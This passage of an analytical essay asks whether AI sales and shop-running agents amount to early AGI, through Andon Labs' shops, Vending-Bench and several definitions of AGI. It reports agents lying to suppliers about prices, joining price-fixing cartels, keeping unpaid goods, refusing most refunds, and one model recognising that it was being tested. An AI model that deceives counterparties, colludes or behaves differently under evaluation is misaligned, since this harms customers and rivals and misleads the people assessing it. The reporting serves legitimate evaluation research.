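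The founders were right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that about $60,000 of the $100,000 remained by September and that revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. The balance had fallen by an average of $8,000 a month, and at that rate the rest would run out by the spring of 2027, with about two years left on the lease. The average probably overstates the continuing loss, since a new shop has to buy its fittings and first stock. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. To buy a can of root beer, he had to order it from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter.

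A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in the same month has done no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* is more positive than these figures justify. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded revenue.

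In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models choose what business to start, run it as a real company and compete to make the most profit. The 15 online shops on display in December 2026 included a seller of same-day funeral programmes and an overnight translation service. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and none was profitable. Many new businesses lose money in their first weeks, so these early results are weak evidence of how well the models can run a business.

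### Kinds of failure, and which have become rarer

*Memory.* The collapses of 2025 have become less common among the strongest models. Andon Labs finds that the top performers keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. But it also gave agents better tools for notes and reminders in the second version, so the improvement may be partly due to the harness. Agents running real shops still have lapses. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. A human manager can also forget a rule, but would probably notice a worker being late that often.

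*Manipulation by customers.* Claudius gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and in the newsroom, a newer model with a supervisor still fell for a forged document. Some recent models do the opposite. Andon Labs reports that in Vending-Bench, Opus 5.5 refuses refunds to customers and Grok 4.7 refuses most refund requests. An agent that refuses everyone is hard to cheat, but it hasn't learned to tell honest complaints from false ones. The need for that kind of judgement about people is a large part of why selling looks like a test of general intelligence.

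The false statements that agents made in early tests were mostly confusions. During Project Vend, for example, Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist. Many of the later false statements are deliberate. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied on day 200 of one run, when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its old supplier's prices. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

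Lying has not declined steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Fable 5 bargained deceptively, which the earlier Opus 4.8 had largely stopped doing. GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests, but GPT-6 Sol did, and it also kept goods it had not paid for. The recent record on price-fixing is better. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and declined each time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

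Rising balances in Vending-Bench show that agents have clearly improved at bargaining and finding cheaper suppliers, but agents running real shops still buy too much or the wrong things. Luna ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026) and too many toilet seat covers. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Someone in the kitchen would have seen the problem, but an agent that knows the café only through messages and photographs has to think to ask. Vending-Bench doesn't test this because its simulation has no kitchen.

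Fable 5.2, a strong model, placed such small orders that it missed wholesale prices, and it bargained so weakly that it paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, according to 新智元. Backlund has suggested that Luna can do each of a shopkeeper's tasks but may lack something more strategic. If he is right, a high score on separate tasks would overstate how well an agent can run the whole business.

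Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* reports that Luna failed to schedule any worker for one day. It is hard to tell whether newer models do better, because the vending machine simulation has no staff to schedule. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, describes a related difficulty agents have in acting without a prompt. A sales agent seldom has this problem because each customer's message is a prompt, but a manager often has to act when no message has arrived.

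### What profit measures

Profit alone is a poor measure of ability, although it combines everything a manager does into one number and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has proposed money-making as a test for AI. In Make Me a Million-Bench, all 15 shops lost money, so a model that never opened a shop would have ranked first by profit. Exhibit Volume had the smallest loss, $18, but had sold nothing, while Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177.

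Luck affects the ranking even in simulation. On the September leaderboard, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (± $2,094) and the older Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 (± $1,181). The $245 gap is far too small to show which is the better manager. Although Andon Labs can run the simulation again, it can't rerun the first five months of Andon Market with different weather and passers-by.

Starting capital also affects results. Luna had $100,000 and could survive months of losses that would have closed a poorer shop in weeks, while a vending agent that starts with $500 has to earn money before it can buy in bulk. Two equally able agents could therefore end up with very different profits or losses, so comparing Luna's loss in dollars with Claudius's would be a mistake.

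Novelty especially distorts the results of real shops. Andon Market advertises its coverage in *The New York Times* and on television, and someone who comes in to see the AI may buy a candle as a souvenir, which has nothing to do with Luna's choice of stock. About an hour into his shift, one clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that two people had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers but bought nothing. Novelty can also hurt an agent's results. A newsroom spent weeks trying to bankrupt an AI-run vending machine, which few would do to an ordinary one.

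Andon Labs benefits from the attention whether or not the shop makes money, so it could have reason to keep the shop open even if Luna runs it badly. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing. In September, Andon Labs began offering others the platform it runs its businesses on. These interests don't make its measurements wrong, and it has published plenty of embarrassing ones.

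The people around an agent can make it look better than it is. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes office machines whose agents made the business decisions but could pay Andon Labs for help with ordering and restocking. At Andon Market, people reviewed and carried out the dismissal that Luna recommended. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions when following them would leave the sales floor unattended, and Luna has repeatedly asked him to remove a built-in electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. The shop might have done worse if he had obeyed every instruction. He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when staff need time off, which the shop's financial accounts would not show.

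The simulation avoids most of these problems, but a model may detect that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set response to price changes. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions. Andon Labs attributes part of the model's low score to its avoidance of risk. A model that used the same information to work out the best prices might score higher than it would in a real shop.

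Scoring agents by profit can also reward conduct that nobody would want from a real manager. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told in its prompt that only its final bank balance counts, and it can raise that balance by inventing a competitor's quote or refusing a refund. A real shop that did the same might be sued or lose its customers, perhaps after the simulated year would have ended. Two agents with the same balance may therefore differ greatly in how fit they are to run a company.

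For these reasons, Luna's losses are weak evidence that it lacks general ability. An experienced human manager might also have lost $40,000 in five months on a new gift shop, but no such manager ran a similar shop for comparison. The experiment had no control group, although Retail Customer Experience reports that Andon Labs presented the shop as a controlled experiment. Andon Labs could create one by opening perhaps twenty similar shops with equal budgets, randomly assigning human and AI managers to them, and keeping the AI out of the publicity. It would also have to subtract token costs and salaries from the results, and record every time someone overruled or rescued a manager.

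Until someone runs such an experiment, the agents' recorded errors are more informative than the financial accounts. The mistake with the eggs and the forgotten attendance policy show specific gaps in what the agents notice and remember, and those gaps would matter even in a profitable shop.

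## Applying definitions of AGI based on economic output

Several well-known definitions of AGI depend on money or paid work, although profit is a poor guide to an agent's ability. These definitions seem to suit the claim that sales agents are early AGI, because companies buy these agents to bring in money. They are also easier to apply than Sequoia's definition, the "ability to figure things out", because outsiders can count sales, wages and profits.

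### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, although *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone and does not define the term.

A sales agent can plausibly meet the condition on autonomy. Anthropic's buying agent chooses its own questions, recommends a plan and takes the buyer to checkout. Staff still write its documentation and fix its mistakes, but the Charter doesn't require a system to work entirely without people, and it doesn't define how autonomous "highly" is. The case for Salesforce's Hunter would be weaker at a company where a seller approves every message.

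Whether the agent outperforms humans depends partly on whether performance includes cost. In Tannenbaum's trial, Javo turned about the same share of chats into purchases, bookings or leads as human staff did, at less than 2% of the cost per conversation. A shop owner could reasonably call that outperforming the staff, even though the results were similar. The Charter also doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform. The trial compared Javo with ordinary chat staff, and a company's best negotiator would be much harder to match. Some agents may therefore meet this condition for simple sales, but companies still give most complex sales to people.

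The agent clearly doesn't meet the Charter's requirement of outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work. Suppose that selling makes up a tenth of that work. An agent that outsold every salesperson in the world would then cover 10% of it, and the Charter requires more than half. To qualify, the agent would also have to teach, nurse, keep accounts and perhaps lay bricks, since the Charter doesn't limit the work to desk jobs.

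The agent's base model may be able to do much of this other work with a different harness, but that would make the base model the candidate for AGI, not the sales agent.

"Work" is also ambiguous, because it can mean tasks or whole jobs. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* (March 2026), Huang argues that computer vision became superhuman at studying scans around 2020, but the number of radiologists grew. He says that a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease, and that faster scanning let hospitals treat more patients. If his account is right, AI outperforms humans at one of a radiologist's tasks but not at the whole job. The same distinction applies to selling, where explaining a price is a task and keeping a large customer for ten years is closer to a job.

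The value of work changes too, partly because of AI. Suppose all the work in a small economy is worth $100 a day, and AI learns to do $60 of it better than people. By the Charter's definition, this is AGI. Competition among AI companies then cuts the price of that work by 90%, so it is worth $6, while the rest is still worth $40. AI now does $6 of $46, or 13% of the economically valuable work, even though it can do everything it could before. To avoid this, anyone applying the Charter would have to fix the list of work and its prices at a date before AI took it over.

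### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

The definition gained legal force in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes.pages.dev, 2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as the Charter, but as "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems".

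The Charter's plural "systems" can be read to mean that a sales agent, a legal agent and many other specialised agents together count as AGI, although none of them would be AGI alone. The contract's singular rules out that reading, because one system has to do most of the work.

According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a later agreement, from 2023, added a profit criterion to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Willison quotes a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

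Shorter accounts often mention only the $100 billion, and omitting the other requirement can change whether a system counts as AGI. A sales agent that must meet both requirements fails on "most" however much it earns, but it could meet the profit requirement alone by selling enough. Suppose that an agent raises a shop's revenue by 10%, as Tannenbaum reports for Javo, and that the shop keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Generating $100 billion in profit would then take $1 trillion in extra revenue, from shops that would otherwise have sold $10 trillion worth of goods. No sales agent is anywhere near that, but one could approach it by working in more shops for more years, without learning to do anything new.

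The figure appears to come from finance rather than a theory of intelligence. California Insider reports that a Microsoft memo from January 2023 put the company's target return on its $13 billion investment at $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025. After four increases, the target would be about $191 billion before adjusting for inflation. If the AGI threshold depended on what investors were owed, as the reported wording implies, it would roughly double over the same period even if views about what counts as intelligence stayed the same.

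It is also unclear how anyone would have judged a system's "ability" to earn that much. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, considers OpenAI nowhere near the threshold, since it reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025 and still burned through $8 billion in cash. But a company's losses don't prove that its system lacks this ability, because it can lose money on a very capable system by charging little for it or by spending everything it earns on building the next one.

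In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed claiming an AGI milestone for oneself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also come to regard the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, rather than a single moment. "Early AGI" makes more sense on that view, since a series has earlier and later members, but a contract still needs a date on which rights change hands.

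The clause ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. AGI had been a condition of one of the industry's most valuable contracts for almost seven years, and the companies removed it rather than agree on what would satisfy it.

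### A company worth $1 billion

The podcaster Lex Fridman gave Huang a more concrete criterion in their March 2026 interview. He asked when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and suggested a range of five to twenty years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then qualified this by noting that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever."

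Huang had short-lived successes in mind. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wouldn't be surprised if an agent created a digital influencer, or an app for feeding a virtual pet, that instantly drew many users and faded after a couple of months. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

An ordinary sales agent fails Fridman's test because someone else founded the company, chose the product and runs everything apart from the sale. The agents that Andon Labs puts in charge of whole businesses come closer to starting and running a company, but their online shops have barely sold anything. Huang was also talking about what an agent could do, and no agent has built a billion-dollar company. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Gil Luria, who regards such a company as "a hypothetical" until one person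 with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds one.

The test is much easier to pass without "forever". A company's value depends on what investors expect it to earn. They might pay $1 billion for a company because they believe the AI running it is AGI, and supporters could then cite the price as proof that it is. Requiring the company to stay profitable for several years would remove most of this circularity.

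Huang's remark about Nvidia is weak evidence against AGI because it doesn't place agents below human level. If 100,000 people picked at random each tried to build Nvidia, they would almost certainly all fail too. The remark does show that Huang could accept Fridman's criterion while believing that agents can't build a lasting technology company. According to Kahn, few researchers accept that criterion, because most definitions of AGI cover a vast range of human cognitive skills, and a successful business may not need all of them.

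On 6 September 2026, Huang declared AGI again, this time in response to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. His post mentioned Nvidia's chips but, as Roytburg points out, not the billion-dollar company. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of the chips, with 400,000 more to come. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, responded by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

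Huang plainly had a financial incentive to say AGI had arrived, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* makes this complaint about both of his declarations. The incentive is a reason to want a test that other people can repeat, though it doesn't make his statement false. Less than two weeks before the September post, Huang had told investors that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which is a weaker claim.

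### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

The closest of these tests to running a sales funnel comes from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief and a co-founder of DeepMind. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023) proposes it as a replacement for Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The AI receives $100,000 and the instruction to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* lists the steps, which include researching a business opportunity, producing blueprints for a product and finding a manufacturer, after which the AI has to sell the product.

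Suleyman doesn't present this as a test for AGI. He writes that he is asking what the machine can do in the world, not whether it is intelligent as such. He proposed "artificial capable intelligence", a system that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with little human help, as a nearer and more useful target than AGI. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still described it as the next big milestone on the way to AGI. By his classification, an agent that passed the test would still fall short of AGI.

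Today's sales agents don't reach that lower standard either. They do the last part of the job, finding and persuading buyers, after people have designed the product, arranged its manufacture and decided how much to spend. Fortune (2023) describes the test as a way to measure whether an AI can set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks. A sales agent may plan a conversation very well, but its employer sets its main goal and doesn't ask it to decide whether the company should sell something else.

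There is no public record of any AI passing Suleyman's test. In 2023 he predicted that AI would create and sell products on its own within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. Agents did open online shops, but the ones in Andon Labs' public test were losing money in December 2026. Luna, the agent that runs the gift shop Andon Market, has also lost money. It happened to start with the $100,000 that Suleyman suggested, but running a shop with rent and wages to pay isn't a fair attempt at his test.

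The best simulated result exceeds the tenfold return Suleyman requires, but it doesn't show that the model would pass his test. Gemini 4 Carbon turned $500 into $16,484 in Vending-Bench 2, multiplying its money by 33. However, it had a whole year, it didn't have to invent a product, and small sums are easier to multiply. A single vending machine sells a limited number of drinks, so an agent that began with $100,000 would soon run out of useful ways to spend it.

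Suleyman's test is also very hard for people. To increase tenfold in six months, money has to grow by about 47% a month on average. Most competent shopkeepers would fail, so an agent's failure would be weak evidence that it was less able than a person. As with Luna's shop, a fair test would need human entrepreneurs for comparison.

### The case for measuring by money

Economic tests have advantages over exams. Their results are observable, and the judges are customers spending their own money, who have no reason to flatter an AI. A sale also depends on many abilities, including some that an exam's designer might forget to test. For example, an agent that writes excellent product descriptions but never notices that the warehouse is empty will lose income.

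Earnings are also hard to fake for long. A model may have read about a benchmark during training, as Fable 5.2 had with Vending-Bench, but it can't memorise what next month's customers will want. Luck is a bigger problem, though repeated trials can rule out much of it. If an agent had a 2% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, a company that ran 100 copies would have an 87% chance of at least one success, and could advertise the winner without mentioning the rest. The chance that a single agent, named in advance, would succeed three times in a row is 1 in 125,000.

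These tests also measure what matters to workers. An employer thinking of replacing a sales team will compare the agent's sales and costs with the team's, and won't care whether the agent can do unrelated tasks. A salesperson could therefore lose their job to a system that falls far short of AGI by any broader definition, and an economic measure would give better warning of this than a test of general reasoning.

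### The case against it

The main objection is that income depends on much more than ability. A payment page that only shows prices and charges cards might take $50 million in a morning if it sells tickets to a popular concert, because the musicians create the demand. Similarly, the revenue of an agent selling a popular product may mostly reflect demand for the product.

A capable system can also earn nothing if its developer gives it away or uses it for research that nobody will pay for. Competition can also reduce profits. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic might leave them like Uber and Lyft, which make money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of a $100 billion threshold if only one had a strong competitor.

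Gizmodo mocked Suleyman's proposal as the idea that an AI is smart if it can get rich quick. That is a little unfair, because Suleyman said he wasn't measuring intelligence as such. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who treats a large income as proof of AGI.

Another problem with measuring agents by sales is that one company's gain may be another's loss. If an agent persuades 1,000 people to buy shoes from one shop instead of the one next door, the first shop earns more, but the public buys no more shoes. If both shops use equally good agents, the gains may cancel out. Each agent would then seem to add nothing, even though neither had become less capable.

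Halperin prefers to look for AGI in the economy as a whole, where gains of this kind cancel out. He expects faster growth to raise real interest rates (rates after inflation) by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021. He attributes part of the rise to AI companies' spending on equipment, but he doesn't think rates point to the explosive growth that some AI executives predict. This measure is much harder for a single company to manipulate, but it would miss a fully general system that few people used yet, and it could not isolate the effect of a sales agent.

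The most serious weakness of applying these definitions to sales agents is that profit does not measure how many different ways an agent can make money. Suppose one agent makes $1 million selling a single brand of mattress, while another makes $1 million running fifty unrelated businesses, several in trades new to it. A measure based on profit would rank the two agents equally, though only the second has shown much generality.

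## Applying definitions of AGI based on breadth of ability and speed of learning

Several definitions of AGI measure how general a system is by how many kinds of task it does well, or by how fast it learns new kinds. Both measures, unlike profit, would rank the agent with fifty businesses above the one that sells only mattresses. These definitions often give different answers for the sales agent that a company deploys and the base model inside it.

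### Levels of performance, generality and autonomy

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and found that some left out how well a system has to perform. It proposes rating systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at that level, and is rated as either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

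| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People hired for small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
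| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | The protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

A sales agent belongs in the narrow column, because selling insurance or software subscriptions is a clearly scoped set of tasks. Its level depends on the kind of sale. In Tannenbaum's trial, Javo did about as well as human chat staff. If those staff were typical of people who sell by chat, Javo performs at about the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent Narrow AI. There is no comparable evidence for large, negotiated deals. Deep Blue is two levels higher but still in the narrow column, because greater skill at chess didn't make it more general.

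The closest match in the grid for "early AGI" is Emerging AGI, which only requires a system to equal an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the chatbots of 2023 already met this standard. The label therefore fits the language model inside a sales agent, however well or badly the agent sells.

It is harder to say whether the strongest models of late 2026 are Competent AGI, which requires the performance of a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high. The consultancy Forrester called GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI" in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), but on its own scale, where the term means effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A good sales agent might fit that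 definition, but it would not be Competent AGI in the DeepMind grid.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, because a system can be capable without acting alone. Level 0 involves no AI. At level 1, the AI is a tool that does small parts of a job. At level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3, it is a collaborator on equal terms with a person. At level 4, it is an "expert" that leads while people give guidance or do parts of the work. Morris and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for level 5, full autonomy, which is stricter than ordinary usage.

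Anthropic's buying agent is at about level 4 of autonomy, because it leads the conversation and can take a buyer to checkout, while staff revise its prompt and handle complex deals. An agent can therefore be highly autonomous and competent but still narrow. The Claude system that drafts messages for Anthropic's sales reps is nearer level 3, since a person edits and sends every first message to a new lead.

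This combination is more autonomous than Morris and colleagues expected. They predicted that level 4 autonomy would be possible with Exceptional Narrow AI and likely with Expert AGI, and a competent sales agent is neither. They also suggest that high autonomy may only work well if a system knows when to ask for help and can model what the other person is thinking. A sales agent may get those abilities from the general model it is built on, which could explain the difference. The agent's autonomy would then be some evidence for the claim that sales agents are early AGI.

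But mistakes in simple sales may just be easy to fix. A buyer who gets the wrong software plan can usually change it, so a company can let a mediocre agent work alone. The shopping chatbot that Fang and colleagues studied in 2023 and 2024 did about as well alone as human support, even though models were much weaker then. This suggests that simple sales don't require much general ability.

### Degrees of generality

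Morris and colleagues use only two columns for generality, so a chess program and a system that could do nearly half of all office work might both count as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. Their scale has five levels above a zero point for systems that can do nothing in any domain. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, presents this scale as a reply to Morris and colleagues.

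| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure and type of objective | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in different domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
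| G.5 | Every human cognitive task in every domain | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate autonomy, from A.0 to A.5. They rate Waymo's car A.4 because it drives itself in most conditions, while people monitor it remotely and help in unusual cases. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than the car but less autonomous (A.2), because a person has to start each task and check the result.

Anthropic's buying agent has a profile similar to the car's. It handles simple sales by itself and passes the buyer to a person when the deal becomes complex, which fits A.4. It qualifies buyers, answers their questions and recommends plans for a common objective, which fits G.2. Salesforce's Hunter would be at A.3 in a company where a seller approves important messages.

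Combining different abilities may not be enough to put the buying agent at G.3. Selling takes language, arithmetic and judgement about people, but driving also takes vision, prediction and planning, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Waymo at G.2. The case for putting Luna at G.3 is stronger because it manages a whole shop. Even that is doubtful, since the level requires an agent to operate successfully and Luna does parts of the job badly.

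Five levels are more informative than two, but an agent's level depends on where one domain ends and the next begins. The buying agent is at G.2 if selling is a single domain, but at G.3 if writing, arithmetic and persuasion are separate domains, even though its abilities are the same in both cases.

### Profiles of mental abilities

Another way to measure breadth is to test the mental abilities that tasks draw on. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the theory's sixteen broad abilities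 to ten domains for AI by leaving out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. The last column of this table is a rough and generous count of the points for abilities that selling by text could use, based on the weights Hendrycks and colleagues give to the abilities within each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Exercised by selling in text |
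|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2 (common sense) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 2 (arithmetic) |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 (text only) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 (reading, writing and sums) |
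| Total | 27 | 57 | 49 |

Even a flawless text-based sales agent would therefore provide no evidence on half of the points. It would never have to do calculus, mentally rotate a shape, discuss the Congress of Vienna or identify a wrong note in a tune. An agent that sells by telephone would also have to recognize speech and speak in a natural voice, which are worth another 7 points.

The GPT-5 score is more than a year old, and current models would probably score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues list no later model on their project page, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses their original scores.

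Autonomy earns no points in this scheme, so the feature SellScale advertised, carrying out tasks from end to end, would not raise an agent's score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough. It also notes that the weights of the domains and the rule for adding them up are discretionary. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

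A sales agent's harness hides its model's memory limits more than its other limits. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as searching a database to make up for unreliable recall, or putting a long history into the context window because the model can't store it. Sales agents rely on both. These workarounds are adequate as long as the documents are correct, and human sellers keep notes too. But the SaaStr agent that kept offering tickets to a past conference could retrieve old articles without retaining the fact that the event had happened.

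*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers a second profile, which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

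To build a profile, testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then calculate what percentage of the people the system beats in each faculty. A system that falls below the median adult in even one faculty has a significant weakness. One that is above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

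This framework is more favourable to the claim that sales agents are early AGI, because a difficult sale can draw on all ten of its faculties. The agent must notice a worrying clause in a long message, remember to write again on Friday, avoid offering a discount it isn't authorised to give, and recognise when it can't answer a question. One of the faculties, social cognition, includes negotiation and persuasion.

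However, using a faculty for one kind of work doesn't show that a system has it in general. Selling by text never involves judging distances, controlling a body or forming a scientific hypothesis. It seldom tests intuitive physics, so it would not have exposed the weakness that led Mona to order 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Some stages of a funnel hardly test the agent at all. For example, Anthropic's design for a shopping agent leaves payment to the retailer's existing checkout or an outside provider, according to the trade news site CMOtech.

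An agent's percentile also depends on whom it is compared with. Morris and colleagues would compare a sales agent with salespeople, while Burnell and colleagues would compare it with adults in general, most of whom have never sold for a living. If the median salesperson is more persuasive than 80% of adults, an agent that equals that salesperson would be at the 50th percentile among salespeople and the 80th among adults.

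Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical systems and give no scores for real ones. They found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. A good salesperson needs all four, so the abilities that matter most to the claim that sales agents are early AGI are among the hardest to test.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that tests of skill do not measure intelligence, because skill is only its output. With enough practice, or enough knowledge built in by its designers, a system can become very good at a task while being unable to adapt to anything else. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given range of tasks.

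The measure has to account for priors, which are the knowledge and structure a system starts with; experience, which is the practice it gets; and generalisation difficulty, which is how far the new tasks differ from what it has already met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

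Suppose two agents each learn to sell boat insurance to 12% of the people they talk to, one after 200 practice conversations and the other after 20,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but if they began with the same knowledge, Chollet's measure would rank the quicker learner far higher. If the quicker learner's developers had first given it a detailed script for selling boat insurance, much of its advantage would come from their work, and its score on Chollet's measure would be lower.

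This standard is hard for deployed sales agents to meet because people supply so much of the agents' knowledge. When Anthropic staff improve the buying agent's prompt each week, the staff do the learning. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on Alibaba's wholesale site is a better candidate, because it revised its own selling strategies and sold more as a result. But it worked with more than 200,000 merchants, and nobody measured how much experience a person would have needed to find the same improvements.

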